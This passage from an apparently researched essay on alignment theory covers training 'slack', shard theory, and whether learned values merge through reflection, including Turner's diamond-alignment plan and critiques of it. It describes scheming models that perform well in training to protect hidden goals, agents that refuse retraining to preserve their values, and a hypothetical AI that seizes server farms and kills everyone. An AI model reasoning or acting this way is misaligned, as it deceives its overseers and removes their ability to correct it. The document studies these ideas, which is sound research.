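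They also tested methods in which an adversary chooses mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. Slack then depends on the mouse's worst mazes rather than its average over all of them. A habit that lowers the score by 0.5 in one maze in a thousand reduces the average by only 0.0005, but if an adversary keeps choosing that maze, the whole 0.5 counts. When 1 per cent of the mazes distinguished going for the cheese from going to the corner, every adversarial method produced mice that went for the cheese, while ordinary training did not. But these methods rely on a good estimate of the best possible score. In the keys environment, one of them did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that score from the mouse's own past results.

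### A model of the odds

Knowing which policies can survive isn't enough to predict which one a learner will reach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they characterize what is possible and don't model the learner's bias towards some solutions over others.

The following illustration adds such an inclination. Suppose training can produce only two policies. The coherent one applies the same ranking of outcomes in every context and earns an average reward of 1.00. The other is a patchwork of habits tied to contexts and earns 0.95. Reward aside, the patchwork is 100 times as likely, perhaps because learners come across simple habits more easily. The odds after training are

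odds of coherent policy = prior odds × exp( (reward of coherent − reward of patchwork) / β )

where β stands for slack. The larger it is, the less a given difference in reward matters.

| β | Factor due to reward | Odds for the coherent policy | Chance of the coherent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | e¹ ≈ 2.7 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.01 | e⁵ ≈ 148 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.005 | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 | 220 | 99.5% |

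The numbers are made up, but they show how abruptly the outcome can change. With the same two policies and rewards, changing the amount of slack takes the outcome from an almost certain patchwork to almost certain coherence.

If both policies earned 1.00, the factor would be 1 at every β, and the odds for the coherent policy would stay at 0.01. If the patchwork earned more, reducing slack would lower those odds further. Reducing slack therefore favors coherence only to the extent that coherence increases reward.

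The formula is more than a convenience. When trainers penalize a language model for drifting from its starting point, they usually maximize

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the new model π depart from it. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the answers to a single prompt, then, the formula is exact and β is the strength of the penalty. Applying it to whole policies is a looser step.

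Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, take that step for an idealized learner. This learner weights each policy by its prior probability times exp(−n × regret), where n is the number of episodes the learner has seen and regret is how far the policy's average reward falls below the maximum. In the simplest version, n takes the place of 1/β, so slack shrinks as the learner gains experience, and the three rows of the table correspond to 20, 100 and 200 episodes.

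They also replace the fixed prior with a measure of complexity, λ, which is higher for policies that need more exact settings of the weights. A complex policy with low regret overtakes a simple one with high regret after about n* episodes, where

n* / log n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

If λ differs by 1, the switch comes after about 90 episodes when regret differs by 0.05, and after about 1,460 when regret differs by 0.005. Inconsistencies that reduce reward only slightly can therefore last far longer than those that reduce it more.

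Elliott and colleagues tested this with a neural network that moves a mouse around an open grid of 121 cells to find cheese. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the mouse learned to go up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret hardly changed within each stage, but at each transition it fell sharply and the estimated complexity jumped.

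We would expect this if training replaced simple habits with the consistent pursuit of one goal as slack ran out. But the environment is tiny, and it often penalized the early habits. Elliott and colleagues also say that nobody has yet worked out how the idealized learner relates to the gradient methods people actually use.

### What the penalty does and doesn't hold back

Slack depends on the penalty's form and reference point as well as its strength. Some trainers periodically replace the reference point, which is initially the starting model, with a recent version of the model being trained. The survey of post-training describes a method, ProRL, that does this to keep training from stalling. In the illustration, if each round ran until it settled, each would multiply the odds by the same factor. With β at 0.05, five rounds would give odds of 1.5 and ten rounds would give 220, the same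 odds that a single round would give with a much weaker penalty.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a penalty that reverses the two models in the KL divergence. The reversed version makes it very costly to give up entirely on any strategy the starting model used, so one might expect it to preserve variety. Nonetheless, if p₀ is the best strategy's share at the start and Δ is the smallest gap between its reward and another strategy's, the others can keep a combined share of at most

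β (1 − p₀) / Δ

With the figures above and β at 0.005, that is about 10 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent under the usual penalty. The losing strategy still fades, but in proportion to β instead of exponentially.

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing average reward makes a policy tend to settle on one outcome, and the penalty only counteracts that tendency. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the probability the policy assigns it. The policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Even with no penalty, an outcome worth 0.95 would keep 49 per cent of the probability against a rival worth 1.00. So whether strong optimization concentrates on the outcome that scores slightly better depends on what trainers optimize.

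These results concern how many different answers a model gives to the same prompt, which is not quite the same as coherence. A model can give the same answer each time it gets a prompt and still apply different values to different prompts.

### Inconsistencies that cost nothing

Even when slack is very low, training removes only the inconsistencies that reduce training reward. Values that conflict between two contexts can survive if the training environments never link those contexts. For example, if every episode starts inside a hall, the agent never has to give anything up to enter, so it can place any value on being there without losing reward.

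Low slack also constrains what a policy does without determining how the network produces that behaviour. Suppose one network has a separate circuit for each of ten mazes, while another has a single circuit that finds the cheese in any of them. If both solve all ten perfectly, they earn equal reward, so even strong pressure for reward favours neither. They might still behave very differently in an eleventh maze. Something else would have to determine which network training produces, such as a bias in the learning process towards simpler settings of the weights.

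Elliott and colleagues found that after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, the estimated complexity of the network gradually fell in every run, though the policy barely changed. Training was reorganizing the network with almost no difference in reward to guide it. The complexity estimate doesn't show whether several mechanisms were merging into one, so the result shows only that a network's internals can change while its behaviour stays nearly the same. Coherent behaviour during training is therefore weak evidence against shards.

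### When the reward is wrong

Low slack also makes errors in the reward matter more. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied small simulated environments where they knew both the true reward and a flawed proxy. They gave the agent a bonus for acting randomly, or made its choices noisy, then increased optimization pressure by reducing the bonus or the noise. As the pressure increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments across a wide range of settings. In the rest, it never fell below an earlier peak.

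Their explanation is geometric. Early in training, many changes to the policy increase both rewards. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, such as the time available, and can then increase the proxy reward only by giving something up.

A hypothetical cleaning robot has ten hours to divide between scrubbing floors and tidying whatever a camera can see. The proxy gives it 1 point for each hour of scrubbing and 2 for each hour of tidying, while the owner values these hours at 1 and 0.25. If the robot starts with no hours spent on either task, the steepest way to increase the proxy is to add two hours of tidying for each hour of scrubbing. The ten hours run out at 3⅓ hours of scrubbing and 6⅔ of tidying, where the proxy is 16.7 and the owner's value is 5. After that, the robot can increase the proxy only by replacing scrubbing with tidying. Spending all ten hours on tidying raises the proxy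 to 20 but lowers the owner's value to 2.5.

The final robot is also the most single-minded. Less thorough training would have left it with a mixture of useful habits, but thorough training removed the better habit. Low slack can therefore increase coherence by favouring a misaligned goal over a partly aligned mixture.

Carlsmith makes a related point about models with an entirely different goal from the intended one. In a low-slack process, a model trained to help scientists is unlikely to end up with a general curiosity, since following its curiosity would sometimes distract it from helping. But this assumes that the model acts on its curiosity during training. If it understood its situation, it might decide to earn as much reward as it could now so that it could satisfy its curiosity later. Such a model loses no reward by having the wrong goal, except any lost to the extra reasoning.

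### Does broader training select for reward?

Chan, who broke shard theory into nine theses, thinks that selection for reward will become harder to escape as AI training grows broader. Each new kind of task breaks some correlations between reward and the things that usually accompany it. Models that pursue those things then get less reward, and training favours models that pursue a representation of the reward itself. Chan bases much of this on research into image classifiers and similar systems, where rebalancing the training data and retraining often removes a misleading correlation.

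In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, broader training raises α until it exceeds ε. Their mice support this part of Chan's argument, since a large enough proportion of situations that distinguished the proxy from the goal did remove the proxy. However, the mice learned to pursue cheese, not necessarily reward, because nothing in the environment separated the two. Chan's further claim that what remains is a representation of reward is about reward-seeking and needs separate evidence.

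Byrnes objected that a training run is part of a larger process. Selection within the run favours more reward, but programmers don't want their systems to hack the reward, so they will choose the methods, architecture and length of training to try to keep the run from reaching maximum reward.

Chan asked how developers would decide when to stop. Presumably they would stop when some other measure looked good, such as the opinion of people who tested the model. That measure is a second proxy, so the whole process then selects for something like the sum of the two. Chan also doubted that developers would keep the two separate for long, since models usually do better on a measure when trained on it directly.

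Turner disagreed that stopping early resembles training on a sum. A reward changes the weights after every batch of experience, while a stopping rule only picks one of the versions that training has already produced. He suggested considering how much selection is possible by running the same training from 12 random starting points. Choosing the best of 12 supplies at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits. In the illustration above, the coherent policy has about a 1 per cent chance before taking reward into account. Picking a coherent run whenever the 12 included one would raise that chance to about 11 per cent, whereas reducing β to 0.005 raised it to 99.5 per cent.

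Turner is right about a single choice among a few runs. But over years of development, companies make many such choices and carry successful methods over to the next model, so the selection adds up. Chan's argument about a second proxy is therefore stronger for an industry than for one training run. This still doesn't show that the resulting models care about either proxy. As Turner says of selection arguments generally, the outcome also depends on which changes the learning process can make. He gives the example of wolves with sniper rifles, which would have a huge advantage, but no series of mutations leads to them.

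### Evolution, brains and language models

People on both sides of these arguments appeal to evolution or to the human brain, and slack affects how informative those comparisons are. Carlsmith thinks evolution has left people plenty of slack so far, since they could be doing far more to spread their genes. If selection continued for much longer, he can imagine it producing creatures that actively tried to spread their genes. The brain's reward system also seems to leave a lot of slack, since many people could get more pleasure by pursuing it more directly and are under little pressure to change.

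*On "slack" in training* tentatively ranks pretraining as having less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows it. The table also lists what each process would favour with no slack.

| Process | Feedback | Slack so far | What zero slack would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Survival and number of descendants | Large | Leaving as many descendants as possible |
| Human reward system | Pleasure and pain throughout life | Large | Getting as much reward as possible |
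| Pretraining | A prediction error for every token | Fairly small | Matching the text of every kind of writer |
| Reinforcement learning on a language model | Often one score per answer | Probably larger than in pretraining | The highest score on each training task |

Evolution leaves slack partly because it receives so little feedback. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business in which the only feedback is whether the firm goes bankrupt. The owner makes perhaps billions of decisions and gets a single bit of information about all of them. Selection can then work only by comparing many firms over a long time, and only if successful firms can be copied. The essay says inefficient companies persist alongside much better ones partly because companies can't copy themselves accurately. A trained network can be copied exactly, and each update uses feedback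 on specific actions, so AI training can leave much less slack.

This weakens an argument for shard theory. Turner's examples, that people don't maximize their number of children and mostly avoid wireheading, both come from processes with a lot of slack. They show that reinforcement and selection can leave learners with goals other than reward or reproduction, but they give little evidence about what would happen under much heavier pressure. Carlsmith adds that people who did wirehead would leave fewer descendants, so evolution may have separately selected against wireheading.

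Pretraining shows that low slack needn't favour coherence. To predict text well, a network has to express different values when it continues a vegan's blog than when it continues a butcher's memoir. If it carried one set of preferences into everything it wrote, it would predict worse. This is the case in the table of odds where the patchwork scores higher than the coherent policy, so stronger optimization makes a single set of values less likely. By the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model has therefore learned to change its apparent values with the context. Whether it stops depends on whether its new tasks reward consistency.

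### How far experiments test this

To isolate slack, an experimenter would keep the tasks, reward and starting model the same, vary only the penalty for drifting or the amount of reinforcement, and check how consistently the resulting models choose across contexts, including some absent from training. None of the experiments described here does this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly varied the training mazes. Elliott and colleagues followed the mouse through training but did not test how consistent its values were. Karwowski and colleagues controlled the optimization pressure exactly and measured the true reward, but in environments small enough to solve without a neural network.

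For language models, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* proposes an experiment that comes closer. The essay is about whether models like DeepSeek R1, which write out long chains of reasoning, might scheme, meaning perform well in training to protect their long-term goals. The experimenter would start with a model whose reasoning includes a short passage of scheming before each answer, then apply about as much reinforcement as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1, received. The passage contributes nothing to the answer, so a process with little slack should remove it. The essay only predicts the result, giving a 75 per cent probability that the passage would survive even with a mild penalty on length.

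The essay gives two reasons for thinking that R1's training left so much slack. First, reinforcement added little information. A few megabytes of R1's transcripts are enough to teach its way of reasoning to the base model, whereas what the base model learned in pretraining takes up terabytes of weights. Second, most of the pressure went into improving skill. R1 was probably trying its hardest at mathematics within the first 10 of about 10,000 training steps, and spent the rest learning which methods work. If so, training can optimize a model heavily while putting hardly any pressure on what it is trying to do.

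In reply, a commenter pointed to an experimental OpenAI model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning to make it more capable. The model speculated at great length about what the reward might look like across many environments, and it became much more aware of its situation during that training. The essay's author answered that the examples came from environments whose prompts hinted at breaking rules. The case suggests that more reinforcement can change how a model thinks about its tasks, which R1 alone would not have led us to expect. But a longer training run changes both a model's abilities and its slack, so we can't tell which change produced the speculation.

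### Is less slack better?

Carlsmith thinks trainers may be able to reduce slack, for instance by training for longer on more data, and he leans towards thinking they should, because they could then be more confident about what kind of model they will get. Some people accept that human raters will occasionally reward dishonest or manipulative answers, but hope that models will turn out honest anyway because training leaves enough slack. Carlsmith calls this wishful thinking, since slack lets a model depart from what the reward favours without steering it towards honesty. He mentions one possible reply, that a policy such as "just be honest" may be simpler than one that lies whenever lying would be rewarded. Some humans seem to settle on the honest policy even though honesty isn't always rewarded.

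In the formula for the odds, slack shifts weight from reward to the prior, so it helps if the prior is better than the reward. There is little reason to expect this for a network that starts from random weights. A language model's prior is what it learned from human writing, which the essay on reasoning models describes as mostly benign. For example, people in human texts who work hard at mathematics problems are rarely plotting against their teachers. The essay gives this as one reason for lowering an estimate of the probability of scheming, in the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, from about 25 to about 15 per cent.

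Shard theory offers a similar reason to value slack. If a model's decent values are habits that training rewarded in some contexts, a process that tolerates small losses will let the model keep them in contexts where they lead to slightly worse results. It will tolerate bad habits equally, so slack helps only if the model's habits were mostly good to begin with.

One argument for low slack is that it might remove schemers. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about its long-term plans, which could slightly reduce its performance. By one of his rough estimates, this reasoning might use about 0.1 per cent of the computation available for each input. Suppose it lowers the schemer's reward by 0.001. The odds of a schemer would then fall by a factor of only 1.2 at a β of 0.005, but by a factor of 22,000 at a β of 0.0001.

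Such a low β would also remove any good habit that the reward slightly discourages. Suppose a model admits when it doesn't know something, and this lowers its reward by 0.01 on average because raters prefer confident answers. At a β of 0.001, the odds of keeping that habit have already fallen by a factor of 22,000, while the odds of a schemer have fallen by a factor of less than 3. Before using low slack against schemers, trainers would have to correct every error in the reward that lowers a good model's reward more than scheming lowers a bad model's.

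## Do shards merge into one goal as a system learns to reflect?

Reasoning, as well as training, can remove an inconsistency. Someone who buys a pastry every morning on the way to work and regrets it by lunchtime can work out what triggers the habit and start walking down a different street, without any outside penalty. Turner expects trained systems to do something similar once they can reflect, meaning that they can reason about their own values and whether to keep, change or reconcile them.

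### How a planning shard gets ahead

Chan illustrates his fifth thesis, that planning shards gradually take power from the rest, with a toy model in which shards recommend different actions. Each shard has a logit, and the agent chooses which shard to follow by the softmax function, which for two shards is the formula that the baby used to choose between reaching and looking away. If the stronger shard's logit is ahead by *d*, the agent follows it with probability

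1 / (1 + e^−d)

| Lead of the stronger shard | Decisions it controls | Decisions its rival controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

Chan assumes the planning shard's logit keeps rising while its rival's does not, because the agent now avoids situations where the rival would earn reward. The rival's share of decisions then falls towards zero.

We can estimate how long this takes with the REINFORCE rule. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when it follows the planning shard and 0 otherwise, and the step size is 0.1. If every decision changed the logits by the average amount, the lead would reach 3 after about 130 decisions and 5 after about 790. Progress slows as the lead grows, as it did for the baby. If following either shard earned the same reward, the lead wouldn't change on average, however far ahead one of them was. So the planning shard can't take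 over just by being ahead. It has to earn more reward than the other shard, or keep the agent out of situations where the other shard would earn any.

Keeping the agent away from a trigger doesn't necessarily weaken the habit, though. The learning rule mainly changes computations that were active, so a habit that nothing triggers may stay just as strong. After a year on the other street, the pastry buyer may still go into the bakery if roadworks send her past it. Chan suggests that regularization, which in many training methods shrinks weights that aren't contributing, would make the habit fade faster. If each update shrank the unused weights by 0.01 per cent, they would shrink to about 37 per cent of their original size after 10,000 updates.

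A small share of decisions can also matter if one of them is irreversible. At a lead of 5, the weaker shard has roughly an even chance of determining at least one of a hundred decisions.

### Four possible outcomes

Chan expects agents to become more coherent, but doesn't know whether this would look like a power grab or like shards merging and reconciling. There are at least four possibilities:

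| Outcome | What happens to weaker shards | What we would expect to see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one shard | They lose their influence | One value explains the agent's choices, even in contexts where another used to win |
| Bargain among shards | Those that take part keep a share | Choices fit one ranking, which includes several values |
| Systematization | They become special cases of a simpler principle, or disappear | The agent follows the principle even where it contradicts the values it came from |
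| Lasting plurality | They keep their influence in their own contexts | The agent's values still vary with context, however well it reasons |

An agent ends up with one goal in the everyday sense only if one shard takes over. Bargaining between shards could produce a single utility function, but that function might have a term for every shard that took part.

One contributor to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* expects a more agentic shard, or a set of them, to end up in control, though not necessarily the shard that was strongest in training. A commenter on Soares's essay *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) argues that reflection will mostly preserve whatever is closest to the planning machinery that does the reflecting. He would expect shards for doing science or seeking power to have an advantage. As an example,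 he describes his urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees it. He doesn't think eating ice cream is morally valuable, and he works around the urge when he plans. He worries that an AI would work around its safety-related shards in the same way.

### Systematization

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes a different process in *Value systematization* (2023), in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that seems useful.

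Ngo thinks the process balances simplicity against what he calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values and goals. In neural networks, training's bias towards simple solutions could favour simplicity, and its small changes to the weights could provide some of the conservatism. In his examples, an AI's curiosity, desire for more tools and stockpiling of resources might become "gaining power over the world", while human morality and cooperation with other AIs might become "benevolence towards other agents". The first would be disastrous and the second perhaps welcome, and Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict which would happen.

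Simplification can also make values narrower, which he calls concretization. An AI that values resources in general may end up valuing only money if it is trained further in a setting where money is the only resource. If all but one of an agent's values have become cases of a single principle, the remaining value accounts for much of the complexity, so dropping it would simplify the agent a good deal. Even a strong value could therefore disappear because it didn't fit with the others.

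A commenter on *Value systematization* asks why an agent would replace its values with a simpler rule. If it cares about X, Y and Z, and a simple rule W generates all three, it can use W for quick calculations and still check the results against X, Y and Z. The commenter compares the agent to someone who wants a certain gear to turn once a minute. Learning what the gear does for the rest of the machine gives that person no reason to want it to turn at another speed.

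Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to check against. Before Darwin, people noticed that organisms seemed well fitted to their surroundings, but the idea was mixed up with theology. Darwin's theory explained fitness and also changed what people meant by it. Similarly, someone with two moral rules may have no way to decide cases where they conflict, and may be unsure what counts as lying. Adopting a simpler principle settles those questions but changes some of the rules.

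This gives an agent a reason to address gaps and conflicts, but doesn't show that the agent will choose a simpler principle. Another commenter points out that the agent could instead add an exception, such as "in this situation, the first rule wins". Chess experts learn roughly this way, and their rules become more fine-grained as they improve. An agent that resolved moral conflicts this way would develop more complicated values as it reflected.

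Ngo expects AIs to systematize their values less than people do. Brains are much more limited in size and data than artificial networks, so people need simple principles more. Even people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. These points make it more plausible that a large network would keep several separate values, unless its developers deliberately push it towards simplicity.

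### Why present values might resist change

Value drift is a gradual change in an agent's values, for example through further training. An agent that can foresee drift will judge it by its current values. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* summarizes the shard theorists' view that a shard for getting paperclips counts against any action that would remove the shard, because removing it would mean fewer paperclips. So shards that already steer the agent will tend to stay.

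The agent might still accept some changes to its values. Suppose it makes 100 diamonds a year by spending all its effort on them. More training would double its skill but also make it care about other things, leaving only 40 per cent of its effort for diamonds. It would then make 80 a year, so by its present values it should refuse the training. If it expected to spend 60 per cent of its effort on diamonds, it would make 120 and should accept.

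The argument works best for desires about the future. In comments on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes says that an agent that cares about the distant future will not want that desire to change, but that it need not want to preserve other desires, such as wanting to be virtuous. Most people are fairly relaxed about their values changing within limits, though nobody wants to be brainwashed, and some young radicals strongly object to the idea of ever becoming conservative.

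An agent that protects its values will also protect mistaken ones. Byrnes argues that someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up would not make himself believe that the moon is a paper circle on his ceiling. A commenter answers that a person who already thinks the paper circle is the moon would resist correction for the same reason. He would judge the change by his current standard, which counts the paper as the moon, and by that standard caring about a distant rock would make him less likely to succeed. Self-protection therefore helps only if the agent's values are right by the time it can defend them.

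### Training an AI to value diamonds

Turner's plan in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) depends on getting that order right. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values but still test whether trainers can give an AI a value they picked. The AI has to make a lot of diamonds, though not as many as possible, and in the story it doesn't matter if it kills everyone. Turner made up the details and expects many of them to be wrong. He also doesn't think this is the most likely way for very capable AI to arise.

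First, a large network learns to predict several kinds of data and to imitate people doing tasks in simulation, including some who walk towards diamonds because they want them. This should give it a concept of diamonds much like the human one.

Next, trainers put the network in control of a robot and reward it for approaching a diamond. They penalize it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, or a white shiny object that isn't a diamond. A robot that liked gems in general would lose reward by going to the sapphire, and one that liked shiny things would lose reward by going to the white object. The robot doesn't know about training yet, so it can't be hiding a taste for shiny things to stop training from changing that taste.

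Soares expects trainers who aren't very careful to instil related values instead, such as liking glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. Turner agrees that the diamond shard may not form properly, and considers this one of the main ways his plan could fail. But he asks why these values would replace the diamond shard rather than exist alongside it, and thinks fairly simple measures might be enough. Another critic noted that if people sometimes mislabel the objects, the network might learn to predict their labels, including the mistakes. Turner expects a few mistaken rewards to strengthen stray habits, such as turning round near a wall, without doing much harm.

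The trainers then offer the AI lotteries. They give it a positive reward for choosing a 50 per cent chance of five diamonds and a negative reward for choosing two for certain. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so the AI learns to pursue a higher expected number of diamonds, at least in similar situations. It may also start to care somewhat about reward.

The AI then trains on harder tasks, such as chess and real mazes, each with a diamond at the end. The diamond shard grows strongest overall because it gets credit in every task, while a shard for solving mazes gets credit only in mazes. Because using the concept of a diamond keeps leading to reward, stranger concepts that the AI learns later are less likely to replace it.

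Soares doubts that this would produce a capable AI. He thinks that if the training is always about diamonds, the robot never learns to think, and that if the tasks require thinking, the rewards also promote other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replies that his tasks already require thinking, and he accepts that other shards will form. He also suggests that reinforcement could improve the AI's decisions by recombining skills it had learned from people. Human experts are often good at noticing which facts matter but bad at weighing them, and simple formulas that combine the same facts can outperform the experts.

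One commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* questions whether the diamond shard would keep its early lead. The plan needs training to build on successful shards, but a single update strengthens everything that would have contributed to the rewarded action. In very large networks, each update changes the weights less, so what the network learns first may have less influence on what it learns later. The commenter is very uncertain about this. Turner answers that in reinforcement learning, the rewards an agent receives depend on what it already does. This suggests that early learning has some influence on later learning, but doesn't show that a particular shard would keep growing until it could plan.

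### From reflection to a handshake

In Turner's story, the AI becomes reflective because it keeps learning to predict its observations, which now depend on its own choices. He compares the AI to someone who wants pretzels only when there is a bag nearby. If she imagines walking past the bag on her way out of the house, and doesn't realize that seeing it will make her want some, she will wrongly predict that she leaves without eating any. An AI that predicts its future well must therefore learn which contexts activate its shards, and eventually how training changes them.

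If the AI still cares mainly about diamonds, it now has an alignment problem of its own. It wants to become more capable, but further updates could weaken its interest in diamonds, and a new setting could activate its power-seeking shard more strongly than training did. One group of shards might also try to rewrite the rest. The AI can inspect and edit its own weights, so it tests updates on isolated copies and restores an earlier version if its values start to drift. Meanwhile, it takes over the world's server farms and kills everyone, which lets it work on the problem without hurrying.

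The last step is what Turner calls a values handshake. The AI has subshards for acquiring diamonds and for looking at them. When there are diamonds nearby, the looking subshard might make the AI go and look at them and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. If it acquired those first, it could still look at the nearby ones later, which would lead to more acquiring and more looking overall. The AI therefore adopts a more coherent policy, and eventually settles on a stable utility function that applies in every context. Turner expects the AI to make a huge number of diamonds, because reward had most strengthened the subshards that pursued diamonds most aggressively.

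A shared utility function doesn't guarantee every shard a share of the results. Suppose a diamond shard and a weaker shard for making staples agree to maximize

0.6 × diamonds + 0.4 × staples

and that each comet they capture could become either 10 diamonds or 10 staples. Diamonds are then worth 6 and staples 4, so every comet becomes diamonds and the staple shard gets nothing. It does better if some comets are worse for making diamonds. One that could become 10 staples or only 2 diamonds is worth 4 as staples and 1.2 as diamonds. Turner has this kind of specialization in mind when he says he expects shards to gain from trade. When all the comets are alike, the staple shard needs a different agreement, such as a fixed 40 per cent of them.

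Turner's handshake also involves only the shards that are active when it takes place. The AI he describes has a weak shard for human approval, which activates mainly near people. If the AI settles its values alone in a server farm, that shard may not affect the result.

### Does influence in training survive reflection?

Soares's main objection is that the little proxies an AI picked up in training would ruin the plan once it started to reflect. Its eventual values would depend heavily on how it resolved conflicts between those proxies. He gives the example of people who couldn't bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand others one after another, but could drop a nuclear bomb. On noticing this, they might decide to care more about people they can't see, or less about the ones they can.

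Soares also doesn't think we can tell which value will survive reflection from how strongly someone feels it. A person may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet the unease might outlast the enjoyment. He sees no argument in Turner's essay that reflection would lead the AI to care about diamonds in particular.

Turner replies that an AI that decides mainly by asking what leads to more diamonds would protect that value. If it considers adopting a utility function that would produce no diamonds, it will foresee the result and reject the plan. He accepts that a strong enthusiasm can lose out to other powerful values, but he thinks this happens when they directly conflict, as mocking outsiders conflicts with kindness and empathy. Making diamonds and making staples conflict only over materials and energy, which can be divided between them. He says he still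 takes the worry seriously.

A commenter on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* suggests treating reflection as one more context. Trainers could have the AI reflect and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. Without that reward, the result depends on how much the AI's training in mazes leads the diamond shard to activate when the AI thinks about itself. An experiment could address the disagreement in these terms. But rewarding the conclusion might also teach the AI to say what its trainers want, because it will probably understand the training process by then.

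Soares's last objection is that Turner has changed the problem. The original challenge was to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, since anyone who could do that would have learned how to aim a mind at a target. Soares thinks Turner's AI would probably fill the universe with something that isn't diamond, and that even a partial success would teach us little. Turner replies that he never claimed to solve the original problem, and that he thinks it's a bad one to work on because an agent that cares only about one such quantity would be extremely hard to create. He asks why a strong diamond shard would allow a plan that produced no diamonds. He adds that "use deep learning" is good advice for building a vision system, even though it doesn't explain how the finished network works.

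Turner's reply assumes that when the AI settles its values, a shard for real diamonds is strong enough to reject the alternatives. If so, the AI seems to have little reason to choose a future without diamonds. Soares doubts that assumption because he thinks the shards in control could be about thinking, or about things that only resembled diamonds in training, and self-protection would then preserve those shards instead.

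The two sides also argue about human reproduction. One commenter asks whether people will stop having children as they become more intelligent and powerful, since evolution gave them separate drives rather than a single wish to spread their genes. Another answers that people with more education and income do tend to have fewer children, partly because contraception separates sex from reproduction. The first replies that some people still want large families when they have other options. These trends suggest that a collection of proxies can lose much, but not all, of what selection favoured. But they don't test Turner's argument about self-protection, which concerns what the agent itself values.

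### What could go wrong with a good shard

In 2022, Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, examined a more practical version of the plan after brainstorming its difficulties with Udell. In this version, researchers would first study how rewards shape behaviour in existing models. They would then give a powerful model strong shards for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let people correct it, before making it much more capable and letting its values stabilise.

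Kwa thinks even a good shard could lose its influence in several ways during that last step. If a shard for helping people depends on certain observations, it may never activate in an unfamiliar world that lacks them. If it has goals but doesn't stop other shards from modifying them, those shards may overwrite it. Training might also limit how sophisticated the corrigibility shards become while the other shards get smarter. Chan's toy model shows what would happen if the other shards' logits kept rising.

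The shards against working around people could also block too many plans. Suppose the model acts only on plans that pass a vote between these shards and shards pursuing some goal. As the model's search gets more powerful, more of its best plans might involve working around people, so fewer would pass, and the model might end up safe but useless.

More basically, Kwa doubts whether values settle through bargaining among shards. He thinks he cares about animal suffering partly because his culture admires people who do, and partly because he noticed that it resembles human suffering. He also wanted moral clarity, so he went vegan for a month and concluded that he had better moral intuitions when he no longer associated animals with food. He doesn't think a shard against animal suffering simply outcompeted a shard that tolerated it. If philosophical reflection like this changes an AI's values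 before its shards can bargain, knowing the shards and their strengths won't be enough to predict the result.

Turner's response to Kwa mainly rejected the suggestion that the plan might be as hard as the usual approach, which first specifies a correct objective and then makes the AI adopt it. He thinks that approach works against the way minds form values. But in his diamond essay, he admits some of the same uncertainty. He lists as an open question how to connect the diamond shard with the AI's model of itself so that other shards can't remove it, and says that answering this will probably require a better theory of how values form. He also asks what happens if an AI that took itself for a robot discovers that it is running across many servers. A value such as "being near diamonds" might no longer apply to anything.

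Turner, Soares and Kwa differ mainly over whether a shard's influence in training predicts its influence once the AI reflects. Turner thinks it often does if the shard is active in many contexts and connected to planning. Soares thinks small differences in how the AI resolves conflicts could change the outcome completely, and Kwa thinks the prediction needs a theory that nobody has yet.

### Models that weigh their own motives

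The agent that put off crashing its target program during the Hugging Face attack did something like reflection. Its written reasoning shows that a model can describe conflicting motives and choose between them, but isn't evidence that the motives merged. The model's weights presumably stayed the same, so another copy in the same position would start with the same conflict. The agent was also deciding what to do rather than defending its values against change.

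Ngo suggests that such decisions could have lasting effects, because if training reinforces a model's reasoning about conflicting goals in a new situation, its weights may come to store how it resolved the conflict. The experiment by Azarbal and colleagues makes this more plausible, since their model learned the reasoning along with the answers. One could train a model on its own resolutions of one kind of conflict, then test whether it resolves unrelated conflicts by the same principle. That result would favour systematization, while an effect limited to similar conflicts would favour lasting plurality.

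### What a more coherent AI might lose

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI that learns much as a human brain does, with rewards modelled on two human social instincts. It gets one reward when it thinks people it regards as friends are happy, and another when it thinks they approve of it. The first leads it to want a particular outcome, that people feel good. The second leads it to take pride in being honest and helpful and in respecting what other people want.

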